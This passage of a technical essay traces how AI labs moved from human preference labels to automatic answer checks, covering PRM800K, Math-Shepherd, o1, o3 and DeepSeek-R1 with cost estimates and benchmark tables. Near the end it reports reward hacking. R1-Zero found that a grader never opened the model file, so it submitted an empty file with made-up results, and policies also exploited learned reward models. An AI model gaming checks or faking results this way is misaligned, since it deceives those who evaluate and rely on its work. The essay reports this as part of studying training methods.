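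They claim only that copying the RLHF procedure with AI in place of people may not be the best use of a strong model, and they warn against applying the result to human feedback. For Zephyr and models like it, though, the main saving probably came from access to GPT-4's abilities, whether through its answers or its judgements. OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4, so Hugging Face's "no human annotation" means that OpenAI had already paid for it.

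### Dependence on another firm's model

OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to train competing models, which matters little to a university group but a great deal to a company that plans to sell one. NVIDIA generated its first synthetic data with Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, partly because Mixtral's licence was permissive. It then used an early version of Nemotron to generate the next round. The new model surpassed Mixtral, so learning from a weaker model did not limit it to that model's level. NVIDIA's own licence allows others to use Nemotron's output, so they can train on that instead of OpenAI's.

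Ai2 accepted GPT-4o as its judge but was strict about where its data came from. Lambert and colleagues left out a popular collection of ChatGPT conversations because the users who shared them had not agreed to their use in training. They also dropped NVIDIA's human-labelled preference set from the final mix because some of its prompts came from the same collection. When Ai2 updated UltraFeedback's pool of models, it also had to replace some that were no longer available.

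By late 2024, a developer could avoid a commercial judge with almost no loss of quality. In Ai2's comparison of judges, models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, and those trained on labels from the open Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2. The open judge has to run on the developer's own or rented machines, which is probably why Ai2 found GPT-4o more convenient. Checking an answer against a key needs no outside model, although Ai2 began RLVR with a policy already trained partly with GPT-4o.

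## OpenAI's route from human step labels to o1, and how other leading labs explained the change

In November 2024, Ai2 rewarded its policy for matching the MATH answer key and didn't pay anyone to judge the solutions. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had the same competition problems and answer key, but it paid people to check its model's solutions step by step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels. OpenAI was buying more human judgement in mathematics when it could already check final answers for almost nothing, which is the opposite of what the labelling-cost explanation predicts.

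### Paying people to read each step

Grading solutions against an answer key counts faulty reasoning as correct if it reaches the right answer, and doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. On hard problems most attempts contain a mistake somewhere, so a reward model learns very little from one more failed attempt unless a step label shows where the mistake is.

OpenAI worked with the data-labelling company Scale. Labellers saw a problem, its final answer and a solution divided into steps. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. Labellers did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. To join the main phase, they had to label 30 test problems and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. OpenAI then mixed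 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed people whose work got worse.

To avoid paying for labels on obviously bad solutions, OpenAI scored many solutions with its current reward model in each of ten rounds and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answers did not match the answer key. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. OpenAI retrained the model between rounds. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made each label worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. At that rate, random selection would have needed about 2 million labels to match PRM800K, so the free answer key reduced the human work needed but could not replace it.

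Lightman and colleagues call the data collection expensive but give no price. Before filtering, the labels covered 101,599 solutions. If each solution took a labeller five minutes at $30 an hour, labelling would have cost about $254,000. At ten minutes and $50 an hour, it would have cost $847,000. Both are small compared with the roughly $8 million Lambert estimated for Llama 2's comparisons.

The expense still limited the research. OpenAI labelled solutions from only one model and considered it infeasible to collect human data in several ways to see which worked best. For those comparisons, it used the finished reward model instead of people to label solutions from smaller models.

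### Did the step labels help?

A reward model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. It estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and OpenAI multiplied these to score a whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution has ten steps and each gets 0.98, its score is 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

OpenAI generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out from training. The solution that its process reward model scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model, which learns only whether final answers are right, did clearly worse despite being trained on about ten times as many solutions. The gap widened as the models had more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the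 outcome reward model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so OpenAI also ran a smaller comparison in which only the feedback differed. Step labels again produced better results than whole-solution labels. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large process reward model than when they came from the answer key, because the reward model caught solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

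In 2023, feedback derived from people was better than the automatic check, at least for choosing among finished solutions, which was all OpenAI was using reward models for. This counts against the idea that OpenAI moved away from human labels in mathematics because automatic checks had always given a better signal. But OpenAI had not yet trained a policy on the reward models' scores, and the best signal for choosing a solution may not be the best one for a long reinforcement learning run.

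Lightman and colleagues also expected step labels to be useful in fields without an answer key. In those fields, a person judging whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway, so labelling the steps takes about as much work as labelling the whole solution.

### Math-Shepherd: computing in place of labellers

OpenAI released PRM800K to remove what it called a significant barrier to entry for other researchers. Seven months later, in *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) from DeepSeek and several universities presented a way to produce step labels without people. They give cost as their main reason, saying that labelling complicated solutions takes skilled annotators and is "quite costly", and that this was holding back the use of process reward models.

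Math-Shepherd defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, a second model, called the completer, finishes the solution from that step several times. Software then compares each final answer with the answer key.

Take a $40 coat at 25% off, with 10% tax added after the discount. The correct price is $33. Suppose a solution begins by subtracting $10 to get $30, and the completer finishes it eight times, reaching $33 in seven of them. The method offers two kinds of label:

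soft label = correct completions / all completions = 7/8 = 0.875

hard label = 1 if any completion is correct, otherwise 0

Both labels mark this step as good. Suppose another solution begins by combining the discount and the tax into 15% off, which gives $34. Seven completions continue to a wrong answer, but one corrects the mistake by starting again and reaches $33. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, which marks a bad step as good.

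More completions make a hard label more likely to mark a bad step as good. If the completer recovers from a bad step with probability q, the chance of this error after N completions is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is 5%, the chance is 19% with four completions and 34% with eight. Shao and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were right 86% of the time at four completions and less often beyond that. They still used hard labels, with eight completions from a smaller model, because hard labels were easier to train on and soft labels didn't produce a noticeably better reward model.

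Shao and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions by machine and say only that this cost much less than using people. If each solution has six steps, eight completions of each step come to about 21 million completions. At 200 tokens each and an illustrative 20 cents per million tokens, a rough estimate of the computing cost is $850. People would cost about $1.1 million at five minutes a solution and $30 an hour. Even if the computing estimate is ten times too low, the machine labels would cost less than a hundredth as much.

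The team then used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. For Mistral 7B, the base model of Zephyr, the results were:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning with step rewards instead | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards worked best, but judging only the end of the solution gave more than 60% of the improvement on both tests, so a developer could get most of the benefit without any step labels.

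When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated the solutions, a reward model trained on the machine labels chose correct answers to MATH problems more often than one trained on PRM800K. Differences in the data, rather than more accurate labels, could explain this result. Shao and colleagues had about four times as much data, and their labels covered solutions from open models similar to the one they were testing, while OpenAI's labellers had read solutions from a version of GPT-4. With Math-Shepherd, a developer can label a new model's solutions by running the completer again, which makes the method easier to scale as well as cheaper than human labelling.

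The new labels also became outdated. After reinforcement learning, using the reward model to pick answers gave the correct answer to 41.1% of MATH problems, compared with 42.3% for taking the most common answer. The researchers think the policy had become too strong for the reward model that trained it.

Math-Shepherd is the clearest case of developers replacing skilled labour with computing to save money, but someone still has to supply the correct answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls dependence on either human annotation or known answers the main bottleneck for step-level feedback, and tries to remove it by having a model check each step many times and pooling the verdicts. A process reward model is also a learned judge, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using one brings back the gaming and opacity that answer checks had removed.

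### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI calls the process "highly data-efficient" and reports that the model's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

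OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not explain where the rewards came from. The *o1 System Card* mentions reasoning data, scientific literature and paywalled or specialist material from partner organisations, but these are sources of training text. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, relies on a few sentences in the announcement to reconstruct the method.

OpenAI still used a learned judge to select answers. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, and 93% when "a learned scoring function" picked the best of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI had chosen solutions this way with PRM800K, but has not said whether people labelled any of the newer function's training data.

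The gains over GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, varied a great deal by subject:

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests (Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Graduate-level physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
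| Graduate-level biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

The three science rows come from one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, whose questions all have an answer key. Yet o1 gained 33 points in physics and only 8 in biology. Physics questions probably need more calculation, so practice on mathematics would help more with them. The method seems to have improved a particular kind of reasoning, and helped other subjects to the extent that they use that reasoning.

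OpenAI also showed people anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts and asked which they preferred. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics. OpenAI says they did not prefer it for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that they preferred GPT-4o for one of these, personal writing.

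Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, discussed the model's gains in science and mathematics soon after its release, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He thought a big factor was that problems in these fields tend to be easier to check than to solve, an explanation that resembles Wei's verifier's law.

Hunter Lightman, who had led the work on step labels, explains more directly why OpenAI adopted the method. Lightman told TechCrunch (2025) that the team wanted to improve the models' mathematical reasoning, "which at the time they weren't very good at". In the podcast, Lightman said the team had built several bespoke systems for mathematics before a model trained with the new method outscored them all. Lightman read the model's reasoning and saw it recognise that it was stuck and go back, which no earlier model had done.

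Lightman did not name the bespoke systems, but the process reward model was probably one of them. By Lightman's account, OpenAI had already paid for high-quality human labels and changed its approach when something else produced a better model. This is fairly strong evidence that capability gain motivated the change, but Lightman was recalling events after the method had succeeded, and OpenAI has never said that o1's training did not use step labels.

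### Ten times more training for o3

OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April 2025 and reported that performance was still improving after it had increased both training compute and the time the model spends thinking by "an additional order of magnitude". OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to more reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

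People could hardly have judged that many attempts directly. OpenAI has not published the number, but if o1 needed a million attempts and a skilled person took five minutes to judge each one, the judging would have taken 83,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. If o3 needed ten times as many, it would have taken over 400 years. Even with unpaid volunteers, OpenAI would have had to recruit and train several hundred people to finish that within a year.

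A reward model would spare people most of this work, but only until the policy starts to exploit it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in a 2024 post that this does not take long. *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024) quotes his argument, which compares RLHF to training a program to play Go by rewarding positions that look good to people. A reward model that imitates people's impressions will, by chance, give very high scores to some strange positions unlike any in its training data, and the program will learn to reach them. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, instead learned from whether it won.

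Karpathy's argument implies that if a reward model can guide only a short run, it also limits how capable the trained model can become, because a large budget for reinforcement learning is useless without a more reliable reward. Math-Shepherd's reward model, which fell behind its policy after one run, is a small example. Automatic checks don't remove the problem completely. OpenAI noted "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its own tests of o1.

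OpenAI still paid people to evaluate o3. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with particular gains in programming, business and consulting, and creative ideas. Business and creative work have no answer key, so by 2025 the benefits seem to have spread beyond the domains that are easiest to check.

### The reasons other labs gave

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on "objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding contests, and on similar reasoning. He said that every company was still spending little on it, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. The companies were trying to increase their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

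At the time, this training cost about as much as buying human preferences. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 at 147,000 processor-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would be about $294,000, within the $100,000 to $1 million range for a serious preference dataset. The two buy different things, but reinforcement learning was not obviously cheaper, and a company planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it clearly had a reason other than saving money.

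Amodei also argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training even better models, because better models are so valuable. He was writing about computing, but if the same is true of labels, cheaper feedback would lead a rich developer to use more of it rather than cut its budget. Amodei had a reason to emphasise computing, because the essay defends limits on selling advanced chips to China.

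In *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025), Google says it increased the computing power for reinforcement learning and concentrated on verifiable rewards and AI judges "to provide more sophisticated and scalable feedback signals". Of the largest companies' statements, this is the most direct about the supply of feedback. Google still lists reward modelling as one of its main training stages. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 122 Elo points over its predecessor on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, but credits the gain to a combination of improvements.

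*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) described RLVR as a major new stage that developers had added to supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Karpathy thought models had discovered problem-solving strategies that the earlier methods could hardly have taught them, because nobody knows what the best reasoning looks like for a language model. On this view, people could not have written suitable examples at any price.

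More recently, in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the company's researchers concentrate on mathematics because the problems are clear, answers can be checked and nobody disputes the result. The researchers hope that the ability to find and correct mistakes will carry over to fields such as biology and materials science.

Sorted by the reason given, the statements look like this:

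| Who and when | Reason given | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, December 2023 | Skilled step labels are costly | Labelling cost |
| Karpathy, 2024 | Policies soon exploit a reward model trained on preferences | Capability gain and scalability |
| OpenAI on o1, September 2024 | Results keep improving with more training | Capability gain |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Large gains on measurable tasks for little money | Capability gain |
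| OpenAI on o3, April 2025 | Ten times more computing still helps | Capability gain |
| Google in *Gemini 2.5*, July 2025 | Feedback is more sophisticated and scalable | Scalability and capability gain |
| Lightman to TechCrunch, August 2025 | Models were poor at mathematics | Capability gain |
| Karpathy, December 2025 | Models find strategies that earlier methods could not teach | Capability gain |
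| Bubeck in The Decoder, about 2026 | Answers are checkable and beyond dispute | Capability gain |

Only Shao and colleagues give the price of labels as the reason. The large companies talk mostly about better models, and when they mention scale they usually mean computing. Brown, for example, called o1's method "a clean, scalable approach" because the model improved when it had longer to think. His remark is about capability and isn't evidence of whether OpenAI was short of labellers.

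This pattern probably arises partly because a product announcement has to explain why the new model is better, and customers don't care what the developer saved on annotation. The absence of labelling cost from o1's announcement is therefore weak evidence that cost didn't matter. Lightman's account of how the team abandoned its earlier systems is more informative because it describes a decision.

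### What the missing budgets would show

OpenAI has not published what it paid for PRM800K, whether it bought more step labels afterwards, or what it spent on human data for o1 and o3. Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures for their reasoning models. Without these figures, it is unclear whether automatic checks replaced human work or were an extra expense. Lambert reports that reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF, which fits Karpathy's description of this training as an added stage.

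It is also unclear how much human work went into the checks. o1 needed problems with reliable answers, and OpenAI could have taken them from existing competitions and textbooks for very little or paid mathematicians and programmers to write new ones. "Data-efficient" might mean that training needed few problems, which would keep the cost low even at expert rates, but OpenAI does not define the term.

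Nothing OpenAI has published about o1 shows how its spending on human mathematics data changed between PRM800K and o1. If spending fell sharply, saving money could have been an unstated motive for the change in method. If it stayed level or rose, with the money going to problem writers instead of step labellers, cost would be a poor explanation.

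## DeepSeek-R1: automatic checks in place of a reward model

OpenAI has published almost nothing about how it rewarded o1. DeepSeek released two comparable reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives their reward rules, training length and computing cost. R1-Zero learned from automatic checks alone, while R1, the version meant for users, also learned from AI judgements and some human work.

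### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and went straight to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. At each step the policy received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, which made 512 rollouts. Programs then scored every rollout:

reward = accuracy + format

A program determined the accuracy reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key, or by running code against tests. Rollouts earned the format reward for keeping their reasoning inside the required markers, and neither reward depended on the quality of that reasoning.

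The training algorithm was GRPO, which Ai2 also adopted for OLMo 2. It compares each rollout with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If 15 are right, each of them has an advantage of only +0.26, while the single wrong answer has −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

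GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy, and applies a small penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point over a long run.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers also grew much longer. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped, so some of the late gain came from allowing longer answers. By the end, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

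### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek argues that relying on reasoning written by people "hinders scalability and introduces cognitive biases", and that a model trained to copy people can't find better methods than theirs. Human solutions often leave out the points where the writer reconsidered or checked a step, and DeepSeek thinks a model needs to learn to do both.

DeepSeek-R1 rejected learned reward models for a different reason. It found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the whole process. This applied both to process reward models and to models that score whole solutions.

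DeepSeek lists process reward models among its failed attempts. They were good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used PRM800K. But a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and its correctness is hard to judge. DeepSeek found that labels made by models may not be good enough, and that manual labelling does not scale well.

DeepSeek does not mention the price of a label in any of these reasons. Its arguments about human-written reasoning and step labels concern scale, and its arguments about imitation and reward hacking concern capability. It does mention the computation needed to retrain a reward model.

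### What human grading would have cost

R1-Zero's training needed a grade for every rollout:

10,400 steps × 512 rollouts = 5,324,800 grades

Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison of two summaries costs $0.67. At that price, human grading would have cost about $3.6 million. R1-Zero used about 101,000 processor-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $2 each, for a total of $202,000. The grading would have cost nearly 18 times as much as the computing.

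The $3.6 million estimate is probably far too low if people had to read the answers, because the $0.67 covers only 304 words. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 6,600 words, on problems from 2024 mathematics contests. At the same rate per word, reading one solution would cost $14.50, and reading all the rollouts would cost $77 million. The $77 million is closer to an upper limit, because R1-Zero's answers were shorter for much of its training.

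However, the checking program did not evaluate the reasoning. If people had only compared final answers with the key, at five seconds each and $30 an hour, the work would have cost about $222,000. That would have been affordable but pointless, since a program does the same job for almost nothing.

The more serious obstacle to direct human grading was speed, as it would have been for o3. R1-Zero's run took about 198 hours, or 69 seconds per step. If grading each rollout took five minutes, DeepSeek would have needed more than 2,200 people working at all times to keep up.

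But a reward model would have spared people from grading every rollout. For R1's general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons. An AI judge supplied those labels, but the number gives an idea of what a human-trained reward model would have cost:

| What people would do | Judgements | Assumed price each | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade every R1-Zero rollout, at the price for summaries | 5.3 million | $0.67 | $3.6 million |
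| Read every rollout in full | 5.3 million | $14.50 | $77 million |
| Label one reward model's data, at the price for summaries | 66,000 | $0.67 | $44,000 |
| The same, at the top of the usual range | 66,000 | $10 | $660,000 |
| The same, reading two long mathematics solutions each time | 66,000 | $29 | $1.9 million |

At the lowest of these prices, one set of human comparisons would have cost less than a quarter as much as R1-Zero's computing. A company that could use 512 Nvidia H800 processors for a single run could surely have afforded even $660,000. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together also excludes the cost of training earlier, smaller models on other processors.

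The price of human labels can't explain why DeepSeek chose not to use a reward model for mathematics. It could have trained one on labels from an answer key or from Math-Shepherd without paying annotators.

The automatic checks also required human work, because somebody had to write the questions and answers. DeepSeek says its 10,400 training steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Its description of the data covers only about 80,000 (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), and the difference is unexplained. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and many logic puzzles came from the web, so DeepSeek was mostly reusing work that other people had done.

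### Would a reward model have been reliable enough?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a policy can be optimised for a reward model's scores before the policy's answers get worse. Using human judgement would have taken too many labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to assess the results.

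The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Training beyond the peak makes the policy worse even though its measured reward still improves.

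These reward models had learned from 90,000 comparisons, more than DeepSeek's 66,000, and the gold model labelled the comparisons with perfect consistency, which people never do. Penalising the policy for drifting did not measurably improve the gold score it could reach. But larger reward models held up better, and the largest one tested had only 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek's reward model had the same architecture as R1, which is more than 200 times bigger, so it might have held up for much longer.

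Buying more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support, in a simplified model where answers vary randomly in quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, σ is how much answers differ in quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large, the number of comparisons sets the limit. Increasing the comparisons from 66,000 to 660,000 then raises the limit by 9% if p is 1, and by 15% if p is 0.01. At $0.67 each, the extra comparisons would cost about $400,000.

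In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the gains followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but on either curve each further gain needs many more comparisons. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy. If the law also holds in those settings, the limit matters most for a long run such as R1-Zero's, because DeepSeek wanted the policy to change a lot. Unlike a reward model, an answer key stays correct however much the policy changes.

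DeepSeek's direct evidence of reward hacking comes from its helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the policy's reward rose while its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. That decline could also mean that training improved one skill while weakening another. Checking whether people still preferred the answers would have been a better test. An AI judge supplied the labels for this reward model, so the result doesn't show that one trained on human labels would have failed in the same way. DeepSeek also doesn't report a run that replaced the answer key with a reward model trained on human judgements of mathematics.

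Still, DeepSeek acted on the result by using preference rewards for only 400 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that more could lead to reward hacking. If a reward model for mathematics had also stayed reliable for only 400 steps, R1-Zero's run would have needed 26 sets of fresh comparisons. These would have cost $1.15 million at $0.67 per comparison, or $17 million at $10. If each new set took a week to collect, the eight-day run would have lasted about six months. An unreliable reward model can therefore make a modest labelling bill large, and the delay would probably have mattered more to DeepSeek than the money.

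The best-supported explanation for DeepSeek's use of automatic checks in mathematics and programming is that they are more reliable than a reward model. Gao and colleagues' experiments gave reason to expect that a model trained against a reward model would learn to exploit its errors, and DeepSeek reports having seen this happen. Ai2 had also found in Tülu 3 that adding a reward model's scores to an automatic check made results on grade-school mathematics worse. However, nobody has published a direct comparison between automatic checks and a large, regularly updated reward model trained on human preferences.

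### Learning to pass checks

Automatic checks have their own weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as analysing logs and processing data, in which they could either do the work or exploit a flaw in the grading. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of runs, the highest rate of the 13, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, cheated in 0.6%.

In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script and found that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file along with plausible made-up results, and its reasoning described this as producing a valid submission in the time available.

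The two DeepSeek models differ in their whole post-training, so the gap may not come from verifiable rewards alone. DeepSeek-V3 had also learned to follow instructions and behave like an assistant, which R1-Zero had not. The tasks also differed from those in R1-Zero's training, so the result doesn't show that R1-Zero cheated on DeepSeek's own checks. But it suggests that a policy trained only to pass checks may try to pass them without completing the task. Making the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 88% across the models without reducing their success at the tasks.

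### What the checks could not cover

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they are hard to check. Writing and open-ended questions had no reliable check either. R1-Zero was a poor assistant, with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately, in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, a model used these as a guide to rewrite more, and people checked the results.
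2. It ran reinforcement learning with automatic checks, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Automatic checks covered reasoning throughout, and the last 400 steps added general instructions and preference rewards.

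To produce the preference labels, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer long ones. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", but does not specify whether people or models assigned the labels.

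The benchmark results show what each stage changed. R1-Zero is in the table for comparison, since R1's training started again from the base model:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
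| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Stage 2, which relied on automatic checks, raised the AIME score by 15 points but the chat score by only about 6. The largest gain in chat, 25.5 points, came in the final stage, when DeepSeek added the AI-judged preferences. DeepSeek used no new human comparisons for the helpfulness reward. An AI also graded the chat test, which may have exaggerated the improvement. But in late January 2025, people's votes on Chatbot Arena put R1 level with o1 in a ranking that corrects for style.

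Making the model readable lowered some of its scores. R1-Zero beat the final R1 by 9 points on the Chinese olympiad and by 4 on graduate-level science. In a separate test on a smaller model, the reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced programming performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

DeepSeek relied on human labour at several points in R1's development. Annotators rewrote reasoning in the first stage and checked the model's reasoning on general tasks in the third. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation to create supervised examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Two members of the team led data labelling for the whole project. DeepSeek's cost table counts only processor time, so the frequently quoted figure of $294,000 for R1 leaves out whatever DeepSeek spent on this work.

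### When the grader is slow

Software engineering has automatic checks, but DeepSeek mostly left it out of large-scale reinforcement learning because evaluating each attempt took too long and held up training. DeepSeek had about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, while R1's Codeforces rating was nearly 900 points higher than V3's.

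Suppose the tests for a software project take ten minutes and training has to wait for them. Even if the developer runs all 512 sets of tests at once, a step takes about 11 minutes instead of 69 seconds. A run with as many steps as R1-Zero's would last 80 days instead of eight, and renting the processors would cost about $2 million instead of $202,000.

This is unusually clear evidence for scalability because neither side involves human labels. A machine supplied an objective reward, but DeepSeek still limited this training because the feedback was slow. It proposed letting training continue while the tests ran, or using the tests to select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

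The speed of checking answers also helps explain why mathematics came first. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no time, so grading never delays training. Testing solutions to competition programming problems takes longer, but DeepSeek could run the tests while the model was writing other answers.

### Does this training add new abilities?

The capability explanation depends on verifiable rewards producing a better model. Researchers agree that training with these rewards makes a model's first answer more accurate, but they disagree about whether the model learns anything new or only becomes more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

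The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by the same amount, but pass@256 hardly changes.

Yue and colleagues applied this test in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training on verifiable rewards often improved pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it. The trained model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank.

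GRPO's formula suggests why, since the policy can't learn from problems it never solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

To look for the source of the improvement, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write answers but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed. They used a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems at its first attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% afterwards. Substituting only about 4% of the tokens raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the full gain.

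Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised accuracy to 13.2% and produced a third of the gain from training. This supports the view that much of the ability was already in the base model. But a method that makes the base model favour answers to which it already assigns a high probability brought no consistent gain on AIME, so the trained model's later choices contributed something that this method did not.

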